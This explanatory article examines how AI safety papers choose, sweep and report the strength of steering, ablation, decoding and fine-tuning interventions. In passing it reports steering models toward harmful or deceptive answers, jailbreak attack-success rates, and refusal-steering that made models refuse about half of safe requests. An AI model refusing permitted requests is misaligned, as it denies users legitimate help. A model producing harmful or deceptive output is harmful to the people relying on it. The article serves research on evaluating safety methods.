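# How Safety Papers Choose and Report the Strength of Their Interventions

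## The strength settings of safety methods and why papers sweep them

Many methods for making language models safer have a numerical setting, the method's *strength*, that controls how much the method affects the model. In activation steering, a researcher adds a vector to the model's internal state while the model writes, and the strength is a multiplier that sets the vector's size. In safety training, strength settings include the learning rate and the number of training steps. A method does nothing useful if its strength is too low and damages the model if it is too high. Researchers can rarely work out the right value from theory in advance, and Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, call the choice for steering "largely heuristic".

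Researchers therefore run the same experiment at several strengths, which is called a *sweep*. The list of strengths they try is the *grid*, and its *range* runs from the smallest to the largest. A sweep usually produces one *operating point*, which is the full setting (strength, layer and so on) at which a paper reports its headline result or somebody later uses the method. The *target effect* is the change in behaviour the researchers want, such as fewer answers to requests for weapons advice. A *side effect* is any other change the intervention causes, such as lost capability, lost fluency or refusals of harmless requests.

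### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and at each token position it keeps a vector of numbers, h, that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is called the *residual stream*. The model uses the stream to choose its next token, so editing the stream changes what the model does, as *VIAS* (2026) explains in its account of steering.

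After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. If token z has score y(z), its probability is e^(y(z)) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. The software running the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

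### Four kinds of method and their settings

Additive steering changes the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model is running:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the *steering vector*, a direction that makes some behaviour more or less likely, and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Researchers usually compute v by running the model on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that do not, averaging the stream over each set, and subtracting one average from the other. The length of the push is the size of α times the length of v, so a value of α means little unless the paper also gives the length of v.

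Ablation takes a direction out of the stream instead of adding one:

h ← h − (h·r)r

The vector r has length one, so h·r is the stream's component along r, and the subtraction sets that component to zero. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) used both operations on one habit of the model Llama 3.3 70B, answering a mildly awkward request with a clarifying question instead of a substantive reply. Ablating the direction for this habit reduced it from 21 of 50 test items to 9. When the items used to find the direction were swapped with those used to test it, ablation reduced the count from 23 to 5. Ablating a random direction gave counts of 19 and 23.

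The ablation formula has no multiplier. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that ablation gives no control over degree beyond removal itself. Its strength depends on less visible choices, mainly the number of layers. Jalal-Kamali ablated at all 80 because later layers can write the component back if it is removed at only one. Multiplying the subtracted term by a factor λ would make the strength adjustable, with λ = 0 leaving the residual stream unchanged and λ = 1 giving full ablation.

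Decoding adjustments leave the stream as it is and act on the output scores:

y(z) ← y(z) + w·g(z)

The guidance signal g marks which tokens to favour, and the weight w is the strength. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which g is 1 for fifty tokens that matter for safe answers and 0 for all others, and w is 5.0. Because of the softmax, a bonus of 5 multiplies a token's odds against any token without the bonus by e^5, or about 148. Attacks succeeded on 0.5% of harmful prompts with this bonus, compared with 35.0% when random tokens got the same bonus.

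The signal can also come from a second model. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested contrastive decoding, which subtracts α times the scores of an "amateur" model from the main model's scores. The amateur was an uncensored copy of the main model with a prompt that encouraged harmful output. *SafeDecoding* (2024) combines the original model's next-token probabilities with those of a copy given extra safety training, and a weight α ≥ 0 sets how much each contributes.

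Some other decoding methods keep a token only if its probability is at least some threshold τ, then rescale the remaining probabilities, so a higher τ removes more tokens. Others intervene only when they detect a problem. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), for example, a small safety model intervenes only when its predictions keep diverging from the main model's, and how readily it does so is also a strength setting. Papers differ in what they count as decoding methods. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) includes both changes to hidden states and changes to output scores. Neither alters the model's weights, but a discussion of sweeps should separate them because their strengths are in different units.

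Safety fine-tuning changes the weights θ themselves, by repeating a small update many times:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), with L = (1 − s)·L_task + s·L_safety + λ·D

L is the loss, which training reduces. The learning rate η sets the size of each update, and the number of steps sets how many updates there are. The share of safety data is s. The term D measures how far the model has drifted from the original, and the penalty weight λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes that drift. Not every method uses every term. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) combines the ordinary loss on the new task with a penalty on changes in the scores of chosen safety tokens, so that the model can learn the task without losing its ability to refuse. Strength in fine-tuning therefore depends on several numbers that trade off against each other. For example, many steps at a low learning rate can move the weights as far as a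 few steps at a high one. Each point on the grid also requires a training run, whereas testing a new α in steering only requires generating more text.

### What a sweep is for

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists three typical goals for varying a setting: understanding how an algorithm behaves across its settings, finding its best performance, and simulating deployment. Google's guide for engineers, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, advises spending most of the effort on understanding the problem and comparatively little on maximizing the score.

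Authors sweep the strength of safety methods for slightly different purposes. They may want to find a setting worth using, to show that their result does not depend on that setting, or to locate the *failure regime*, the strengths at which the target effect reverses or the side effects make the model unusable. One sweep can serve all three purposes, but a sweep that finds a setting does not necessarily serve the other two.

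Hu and colleagues ran contrastive decoding at five strengths from 0 to 1. The rate of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55% and was lowest at 1, but the quality score for responses that had needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to nearly 0. Both guides above warn that a best value at the edge of the range probably means the range was too narrow. That advice assumes there is a single number to optimise, but safety methods have at least two. Applied to the harm rate alone, it would lead a researcher to try strengths above 1, even though quality had already collapsed at 1.

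Stopping early causes a different problem. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports how often several steering vectors produce the target behaviour and how often they produce degenerate output (broken text). The results for two of the vectors, labelled A and B here, are as follows.

| Strength α | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −10 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: target behaviour | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
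| A: degenerate output | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| B: target behaviour | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| B: degenerate output | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

A and B show no difference at strengths up to −4. At −8 they produce the target behaviour about equally often, but a third of A's outputs are degenerate and almost none of B's are. A researcher who ended the sweep at −4 would have missed this, the main difference between them, and would not have seen that the target effect falls again at −12. A researcher who picked the strength with the highest target effect would choose −10 for both, where 83% of A's outputs are degenerate.

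If the points in a very wide grid lie far apart, the sweep may find the collapse but provide little evidence about settings near the operating point, where a claim of robustness needs it. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that a sharp peak in a plot of a sweep may be an artefact of testing too few values.

A user of the method needs to know its *usable range*, the strengths that give a worthwhile target effect while keeping side effects below a stated limit. Someone has to choose that limit, because a sweep can't determine it. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) sets it at a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on standard capability tests and looks for the strongest target effect within each limit. Raj objects that most steering evaluations try a few strengths and show that the behaviour changes, which establishes "steerability, but not a usable operating regime".

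### Six questions for reading a sweep

A reader can get most of what matters out of a paper's sweep by asking six things.

1. Which values did the authors try? The number of settings tried for a method before its result appears is its *tuning budget*, and a larger budget gives more chances of a lucky result. In the token-bonus experiment above there was one value, 5.0, so it cannot show how the effect depends on the bonus.

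2. In what units? The length of the residual stream varies with depth and between model families, so one fixed α can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) for this reason expresses α as a fraction of the stream's current length and sweeps it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) keeps raw numbers, up to ±5000 on a Gemma model and ±500 on a Qwen model. The tenfold gap reflects the size of the two models' activations and does not make the Gemma experiment bolder.

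3. Where did the range come from? It may rest on a measurement, a pilot run or an earlier paper. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, who compare 23 methods, sweep the "established factors" of each adjustable one. That is fair to the methods' inventors, though if an established range was too narrow, the comparison inherits the fault.

4. How did the authors pick the value they report? The examples they use for picking are the *selection data*. *Held-out data* are examples they look at only after fixing the operating point, and only these give a fair test of it. The rule for picking matters as well. *Playing Devil's Advocate* chooses the strength at which a vector's effect stands furthest from that of random vectors; it flags strengths that degrade the model, but the flag plays no part in the choice.

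5. What else did they measure at each value? A capability score at the operating point alone cannot show where the damage begins.

6. Did the sweep reach the failure regime? If it did not, the upper end of the usable range is unknown.

Later sections apply these questions to each kind of method. The steering half of Jalal-Kamali's experiment is an example. He tried seven values of α (0, ±3, ±6 and ±12), which he chose by reference to the typical length of the stream at that layer, 12.1. The steering vector had length one, so the size of α is the length of the added vector, and at ±12 that vector is about as long as the stream itself. As α rose from −12 to +12, the model asked for clarification on 0, 4, 16, 40, 50, 60 and 86% of the 50 test items, none of which had been used to make the vector.

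The paper reports all seven results, so there is little risk of selective reporting. The abstract describes the effect as a rise from 0% to 86%, which compares the two ends of the grid. The unsteered model already showed the habit 40% of the time, so positive steering added 46 points. The paper notes that the text stayed fluent and on-task at both extremes, but it doesn't give a capability score at each strength. The rate was still climbing at +12, and the sweep never reached strengths at which steering fails. None of this is a serious defect for the paper's purpose, which was to show that the direction influences the habit, but anyone who wanted to deploy the vector would still have to find out how much further the strength can be raised.

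## What steering papers sweep and in what units

Steering papers differ widely on the six questions. The eight papers in this section's table are examples and don't show how common any practice is. Together they use at least four units of strength, so a strength of 2 in one paper may not be comparable to a strength of 2 in another.

### Three methods from 2023

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced Activation Addition, which builds a vector from a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". They multiply the difference between the two sets of activations by a coefficient c and add it only over the first few tokens of the user's prompt. In their reproducibility statement, they report that they "usually" searched between 3 and 20 for c and between 6 and 24 for the layer, but the record of this search "does not have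 complete statistics", so readers cannot work out the tuning budget.

The paper gives little evidence for an upper limit on c. It states that c cannot grow indefinitely and refers to a short table of failed examples, in which a "weddings" vector at c = 100 produces broken sentences. The evidence on side effects comes mostly from low values of c. The general-knowledge test uses the weddings vector, whose standard setting in the paper is c = 1, while the showcased examples go up to c = 15.

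Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, chose a different unit. They steer the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. To each selected head they add

α · σ · θ

where θ is a direction of length one that separates true from false answers, and σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along θ. So α counts standard deviations, and a head whose activations vary little gets a small push. The number of heads, K, is a second strength setting, because every head's push ends up in the same residual stream.

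Li and colleagues varied α and K together on 81 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and settled on α = 15 and K = 48. Their main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. It rises with strength and then falls, because a strongly steered model increasingly answers "I have no comment", which is truthful but uninformative. They have no theory of the best value and leave the choice to users, who may care more about avoiding falsehoods or more about getting answers.

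Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced Contrastive Activation Addition in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The method replaces the single pair of prompts with an average over hundreds of pairs. To choose a layer, they tried every layer at multipliers of −1 and +1 and measured the effect on 50 test questions. They limited the range because, in a pilot run, both GPT-4 and human readers rated the text as worse at larger multipliers. That is a sensible reason, but it means the main results deliberately leave out the range where steering degrades the text. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) used a similar range, ±1.5.

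Very short grids can also make a result hard to interpret. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average probability of a sycophantic answer (one that tells users what they want to hear) was 0.56 at a strength of −1, 0.63 at 0 and 0.60 at +1. Adding the sycophancy vector should have raised this probability but slightly lowered it. Three strengths are too few to show whether the effect peaked somewhere below 1, the vector doesn't work in that direction, or 50 questions were too few to detect the effect.

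### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Anthropic researchers published a method for producing "persona vectors", which represent character traits such as sycophancy. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied it to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with coefficients from 1 to 20 at layer 15. For most behaviours the trait peaks at low to moderate coefficients and then fades, while coherence and relevance fall throughout the range and approach zero at the top. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Such an average depends on the coefficients tested as well as on the steering method, since each extra value beyond the peak lowers it.

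Three papers from 2026 move away from the plain coefficient to different degrees. Raj keeps α but rescales all the vectors at a layer to a common length and reports a relative strength alongside α. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the stream's length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) sets the angle between the stream and the steering direction. The table applies the six questions to these papers and to Jalal-Kamali's experiment on clarifying questions.

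| Paper | Values tried | Unit | Reason for the range | How they picked the reported value | Side effects measured | Failure regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Usually 3 to 20 | Multiples of the difference between two prompts | Not stated | Grid search, incompletely recorded | Fluency, relevance, general knowledge | One broken example, at 100 |
| Li and colleagues | A joint sweep of α and K | Standard deviations, per head | Trial and error | Balance of several scores on 81 questions | Informativeness, change in predictions | Combined score turns down |
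| Panickssery and colleagues | −1, 0 and +1 in the main comparisons | Multiples of an average difference | Larger values degraded text in a pilot | Layer with the largest effect on 50 test questions | Text quality, general knowledge | In the pilot only |
| Bas and Novak | 1 to 20 | Multiples of an average difference | Not explained | Peak of the curve | Coherence, relevance | Reached |
| Jalal-Kamali | 0, ±3, ±6, ±12 | Length of the added vector | Typical length of the stream, 12.1 | Reported all seven | Fluency at the extremes | Not reached |
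| Raj | −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 | Multiples of a common length, plus relative strength | Same grid for four models | Largest gain within a capability limit | Three capability tests at each value | Some values exceed the 1-point limit |
| Aparin and Gaintseva | Cosines of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7; length factors of 0.9 to 1.2 | Angle and length, separately | Not explained | Compared all values | Prediction of ordinary text, general knowledge | Reached at 0.7 when length is fixed |
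| Zai and colleagues | 15 sizes from 0.005 to 1, both signs | Fraction of the stream's current length | Stop when task completion drops below 80% | Largest spread in the target score | Task completion | Cut off at the first failure |

Researchers use random vectors to test whether a steering vector works because of its direction or only because any vector that large would change the output. The choice of unit affects this control too. Turner and colleagues gave a random vector the same length as their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector. With a coefficient of c = 1 it had no visible effect, and at c = 10 it shifted the outputs noticeably, though the text stayed about as coherent as before.

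Li and colleagues tuned α separately for each kind of direction, which is fairer than giving random directions whatever value suits the real one. Random directions did best at α = 20, with a combined score of 31.2%, barely above the unsteered 30.5%. The best truthful direction, also at 20, scored 42.3%. But α is measured in standard deviations, which differ between directions, so the same α can produce a much shorter push along a random direction than along a chosen one. The random push hardly changed the model's predictions. Its KL divergence, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities moved, was 0.02, compared with 0.27 for the truthful direction.

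One of Raj's controls uses random vectors of the same length as the real one. Another scales each random vector until its effect on next-token probabilities, measured on 48 unrelated prompts, is within 10% of the real vector's. The real vectors still produced a clear change in behaviour, and the random ones produced almost none. This is much better evidence that direction matters than a comparison at equal α.

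### The 80% completion filter

Zai and colleagues steered three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters along eight personality dimensions from a typology based on Carl Jung's. To measure the effect they gave the steered model a questionnaire, on which it had to rate statements about itself from 1 to 5 in a fixed format. Their steering formula is

h ← h + λ‖h‖u

where u is a direction of length one and ‖h‖ is the current length of the stream, so λ = 0.2 adds a vector a fifth as long as the stream.

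The main text describes a sweep of λ from −1 to +1. According to the appendix, the researchers start at 0 and increase the size of λ step by step, once through the positive values and once through the negative ones. They use a coarse grid of seven sizes, with five random seeds at each, to pick the layer, and a finer grid of 15 sizes, with 30 seeds at each, to produce the reported scores. If fewer than 80% of the runs at some λ yield an answer sheet that the software can parse, they discard that condition and test no larger sizes in that direction.

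The planned grid runs from −1 to 1, but a pass that fails early covers a much smaller range. The highest and lowest scores in the results come from strengths no larger than 0.5 on Llama, 0.3 on Qwen and 0.05 on Gemma.

The filter is reasonable because an answer sheet that doesn't parse can't be scored. But it also hides what happens once the model starts to fail. Readers can't tell whether the trait reverses at higher strengths, how quickly completion collapses, or whether the failure was isolated and the model would have completed the answer sheet at a slightly larger λ.

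The filter also checks only the format of the answers. A steered model that answers 3 to every statement passes, and a model could keep producing correctly formatted numbers after it has lost the ability to write a sensible paragraph. The results can therefore include answers from models that steering has damaged.

With only five seeds, the cut-off is also noisy. If each seed counts as one run, a pass continues after one failure and stops after two. It would therefore stop by chance about one time in four at a strength where the true completion rate is exactly 80%, and continue about one time in three where the true rate is only 60%. This noise can affect the choice of layer for the rest of the experiment, which is based on the coarse grid. The researchers reduce the problem by looking for a run of effective neighbouring layers instead of taking the single best one.

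The filter also affects comparisons between models. Steering success is measured as the highest score minus the lowest among the strengths that pass the filter, and this difference cannot shrink when more strengths pass. A model that keeps to the questionnaire's format under heavy steering therefore has an advantage. This advantage doesn't fully explain the differences between models, because Gemma's scores moved further than Qwen's on six of the eight dimensions, at much smaller strengths.

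Steering lowered scores far more than it raised them, and no score rose more than 10.8 points above its unsteered level. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the models' high starting scores, but positive passes that ended early could produce the same pattern. Reporting the completion rate at every λ and where each pass stopped would help readers distinguish the two explanations.

### Relative strength

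Whether an added vector of length |α|·‖v‖ is a large push or a small one depends on the length of the stream it joins. Raj therefore measures the average length r of the unsteered stream at the steered layer, on calibration text, and defines the relative strength as

η = |α|·‖v‖ / r

Suppose α = 2 and the vector's length is 5, so the added vector has length 10. Then η is 10/50 = 0.2 at a layer where the stream's typical length is 50, but 10/200 = 0.05 at a layer where it is 200. With the same α, the added vector is a quarter as large relative to the stream at the second layer, and reaching η = 0.2 there would require raising α to 8. Raj solves for α instead, using α = ηr/‖v‖, to compare seven depths in four models at a fixed η of 0.20.

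A raw α from one experiment is hard to reuse in another because both r and ‖v‖ vary. ‖v‖ depends on the layer, the behaviour and how researchers extract the vector. The length of an unscaled vector partly reflects the model's scale, because the vector is a difference between that model's activations, but ‖v‖ may not grow in proportion to r. If the vector is normalised to length one, its length doesn't reflect the model's scale at all.

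Bas and Novak varied the number of examples used to compute their "vegan" vector. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose. They conclude that more data allows more aggressive steering. But they also report that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrinks as the dataset grows, and a shorter vector needs a larger coefficient to shift the activations by the same amount. Part of the effect may therefore come from the change of unit, and plotting the curves against η would show how much.

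The same doubt applies to failed replications. Turner and colleagues repeated some of their GPT-2-XL examples on Llama 1 13B at the same layers and coefficients. Three failed, including one meant to make the model angry and one meant to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The directions may not work in Llama, the layers may be wrong, or the intervention may have been too strong or too weak. Repeating the examples at matched η would at least rule out the third explanation.

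Turner and colleagues had measured something very close to η on GPT-2-XL. At layer 20 with c = 10, their anger vector was nearly ten times as long as the stream it was added to, so by their rough estimate about 90% of the resulting stream came from the vector. They were surprised that steering worked at all under these conditions. Jalal-Kamali's largest setting and the end of the grid that Zai and colleagues planned both correspond to an η of about 1.

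The 2023 experiment was not necessarily ten times more drastic, because Turner and colleagues changed the stream only at the first few tokens of the prompt, whereas Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at every token after the prompt. The formula for η doesn't include the number of token positions or layers steered, so a paper has to report those separately.

There is some evidence that η tracks damage. Across 56 settings in Raj's experiments, models generally got worse at predicting ordinary text as η rose (rank correlation 0.82). But because r is an average, η can be inaccurate for individual tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva found that stream lengths vary far more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen models at most layers, and that the first token of a prompt has an unusual length in Llama and Qwen. Zai and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling by each token's own stream.

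### Angle and length

Even an exact η for every token doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* calls additive steering "non-standardized" for this reason. If a prompt has already pushed the stream a long way towards refusal, adding a refusal vector has a different result from adding it to a neutral stream.

Aparin and Gaintseva put a related point geometrically. Adding a vector changes two things at once, the direction in which the stream points and its length. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the stream and the steering direction before steering. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. The stream then has a part of length rc along the steering direction and a part of length r√(1 − c²) at right angles to it. Adding a vector of length ηr in the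 positive direction lengthens the first part to r(c + η) and leaves the second alone. By Pythagoras's theorem,

new length / old length = √(1 + 2ηc + η²)

new cosine = (c + η) / √(1 + 2ηc + η²)

Both results depend on c as well as on η. With η = 1, three different starting points give the following.

| Cosine before steering | Cosine after steering | New length / old length |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
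| 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 |

With the same α and the same η, a residual stream that initially points away from the steering direction turns by 60 degrees and keeps its length, while one that already leans towards it turns by only 30 degrees and grows by 73%.

Some researchers had responded to this mixing by rotating the stream towards the steering direction while keeping its length fixed. They reasoned that the direction holds the concept and that changing the length only does harm. Aparin and Gaintseva tested both claims on seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They first trained simple classifiers to detect the concept from the stream. Classifiers given the stream rescaled to length one did about as well as those given the original, while classifiers given only its length did little better than chance, so the first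 claim held for these concepts.

In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, changing the length of the residual stream affected whether the model kept working much more than it affected the behaviour they were steering. They steered every token to a chosen cosine γ with the steering direction, then multiplied the stream's length by a factor β. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the target task stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all values of β.

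If a stream starts at right angles to the steering direction, the formulas above imply that plain addition makes it about 5% longer when the cosine reaches 0.3, 15% longer at 0.5 and 40% longer at 0.7. Rotation keeps the length fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva chose the added amount for each token so that addition and rotation reached the same cosine, and found that addition did much less damage than rotation at high strengths. The extra length seems to protect the model when steering is strong.

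The evidence has two weak points. First, at γ = 0.7 the best β was 1.2 in every split of the data, and Aparin and Gaintseva tried no larger value, so the best factor may be higher. Second, ordinary addition with one α for all tokens performed very similarly to a version that afterwards shrinks the stream back to its original length. These two methods give each token the same direction and differ only in length, so if length alone decided stability, their results should have differed as the other pair's did. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the spread of angles across tokens matters too, but they steered only one layer per model, so it is hard to say how much.

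For a given token, η and the cosine between the unsteered stream and the steering vector together determine the stream's new angle and length. A paper that already measures η therefore needs to add only this cosine.

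## How far a steering sweep has to go

Better units make strengths easier to compare, but they don't tell a researcher where to stop. Two made-up curves show the problem. Suppose the target effect and the coherence of the text (whether it still reads as sensible language) depend on α like this:

effect = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(α − 3)))

coherence = 1 / (1 + e^(3(α − 4)))

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
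| Effect | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

A sweep that tests only steering strengths 0, 1 and 2 is too short to show the harm that stronger steering does. Over that range the effect rises to 0.12 with no harm, so steering looks weak but safe, and increasing the strength seems the obvious next step. That works at 3, but half the coherence is gone at 4 and almost all of it at 5.

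If a user wants an effect of at least 0.5 and coherence of at least 0.9, the usable range runs from 3.0 to about 3.3, and the short grid doesn't test any value in that range. The short grid also doesn't show how close the collapse is. If coherence fell around α = 8 instead of 4, the first three columns would look the same, but the usable range would be about sixteen times as wide.

### Why damage appears late

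Taimeskhanov and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect roughly this kind of curve, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model's vocabulary is divided into groups of equal size, called concepts. Every context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely to follow a context from its own concept than one from another concept. The model stores one vector per context and converts it into token scores in a single linear step. It is assumed to be perfectly trained, so without steering it reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly. As usual, the steering vector is a difference of averages, in this case the average vector for contexts from the target concept minus the average for other contexts.

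In this model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p_α(z) ∝ p_0(z) · e^(αM(z))

M(z) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely token z is after the target-concept contexts than after the others. It is positive for tokens in the target concept and negative for the rest.

Take a made-up vocabulary of four words. After a calm context, "furious", "angry", "calm" and "relaxed" have probabilities of 0.01, 0.09, 0.60 and 0.30. After an angry context they have 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15. Steering the calm context towards anger gives these probabilities:

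| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "furious" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| "angry" | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| "calm" and "relaxed" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both anger words | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At α = 1, the calm context gives tokens exactly the same probabilities as an angry one. Beyond that, the probabilities match no context in the training data. "Angry" peaks near α = 2 and then loses probability to "furious", which has the highest M. A token gains probability only while its M is above the current average, and that average rises with α, so most tokens rise, peak once and then fall. The tokens with the highest M keep rising, those with the lowest keep falling, and tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it.

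The total probability of the target concept, in the last row, follows an S-shaped curve and never falls, so it is a poor guide to quality. It hardly changes between α = 3 and α = 6, while the model goes from producing either of two words to producing one of them 94% of the time.

For damage to the model as a whole, the theory uses cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Near α = 0 the increase is

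ΔCE ≈ ½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of M among the likely next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α. A perfectly trained model sits at the bottom of its loss curve, where the slope is zero, so a small step in any direction costs very little. The target effect generally does have a slope at zero. In the four-word example, raising α from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the gain in anger words by about 19 and the increase in cross-entropy for that context by about 160. A sweep that stays at small strengths therefore makes steering look cheaper than it is. Because the formula holds only near zero, fitting it to those strengths would not locate the collapse either.

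At the other extreme, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows, the next-token probabilities of real transformers approach values that don't depend on the prompt. These models normalise the residual stream before computing token scores. When α is large, the added vector outweighs everything else in the stream and normalisation removes its length, so the scores depend almost entirely on its direction. Cross-entropy therefore levels off. The damage curve is flat at both ends, and a sweep has to cover the range between them to find the limit.

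Several of the simplified model's assumptions are unrealistic. Real contexts mix concepts, and refusing a request isn't a fixed set of words like "furious" and "angry". The simplified model also has no layers after the steered one. The assumption of perfect training matters most for the claim about damage. If a real model is not exactly at its minimum, cross-entropy can have a slope at zero steering, and a small push in the right direction could lower it. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) suggests that very small pushes might act as "beneficial noise". The rest of its results fit the predicted shape. Capability stays largely intact below a steering scale of 50, falls steeply between 50 and 150, and is near zero after that.

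### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including evil, joy, sycophancy and mathematics. The predictions about cross-entropy matched the results best. In all the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength and flattened at large strengths. The predicted rise and fall in the probability of single tokens also appeared widely, although steering at early layers often promoted tokens that had little to do with the concept.

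The S-shaped concept curve had weaker support, and the researchers call this prediction "more often true than false" in the appendix. To measure the curve, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. They told this judge to accept any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence. On Gemma 3 1B, the curve for "evil" rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came mostly from the judge counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter prompt removed most of it. In other cases, punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated.

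### Measured curves that rise and fall

Bas and Novak swept 50 behaviours and found that most traits peak and then fade, which seems to contradict the S-shaped curve. The scoring method may explain the difference. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 rate how well each whole response expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. A string of related words would probably score worse on that scale than with a judge that accepts any one of them. Scoring the same outputs both ways would test this explanation.

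Their curves also differ by type of behaviour. Personas such as pirates, and style cues such as punctuation habits, peaked highest, at modest coefficients. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours such as deception peaked lower and declined sooner. Imitations of public figures did worst, and their quality fell early. A minority of traits, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

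For most behaviours, much of Bas and Novak's grid lay past the peak, which is the opposite fault to the toy grid's. Their grid covers the failure regime well, but it has few points where the effect is still growing, and none between 0 and 1. They also tested whether the gap between positive and negative activations predicts how well a vector works, and found no relationship (correlation −0.05), so measuring this gap can't replace a sweep.

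One of their comparisons shows why scores should be reported with the steering strength. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model, but 67.1 on personas, compared with 88.7 for prompting. The sweep had the opposite order, with a higher peak for personas than for personality traits. The comparison doesn't include the coefficient, so readers can't tell whether the choice of strength caused the reversal.

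Refusal of unsafe requests shows the same rise and fall. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering two Qwen3 models towards refusal worked best at α between about 0.3 and 0.5. At larger values, refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero. Steering also increased refusals of safe requests, which reached about 52% for the larger model on one test set.

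A low score can also mean that steering was too weak or that it broke the model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B towards harmful answers and counted only those that were also coherent. At α = 1, all 313 responses were coherent, but only one was harmful. At α = 3 only 63 were coherent, and at α = 5 only 4 were, so the count at α = 5 could be at most 4.

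Some curves have no single peak. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered one model along five traits that matter for agents. Autonomy and deference strengthened with α up to a sharp cliff. Steering for persistence and risk calibration only suppressed the model's usual behaviour of asking the user, without replacing it. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths, then settled into a different stable behaviour at high ones, so drawing a line between two or three tested strengths would misdescribe its curve.

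Failure also begins at different strengths in different models. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), Mistral 7B gave usable text at every tested strength from −2.5 to 2.5 and none at −6. Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini gave usable text at every strength in the grid, so the same grid reached failure in Mistral but not in the other two. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found the same problem across layers. At a late layer of a 2-billion-parameter model, its fixed grid pushed about 2.5 times as hard as it had two layers earlier, and the text collapsed. At a late layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, most features needed more strength than the grid included.

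### Fitting a dose-response curve

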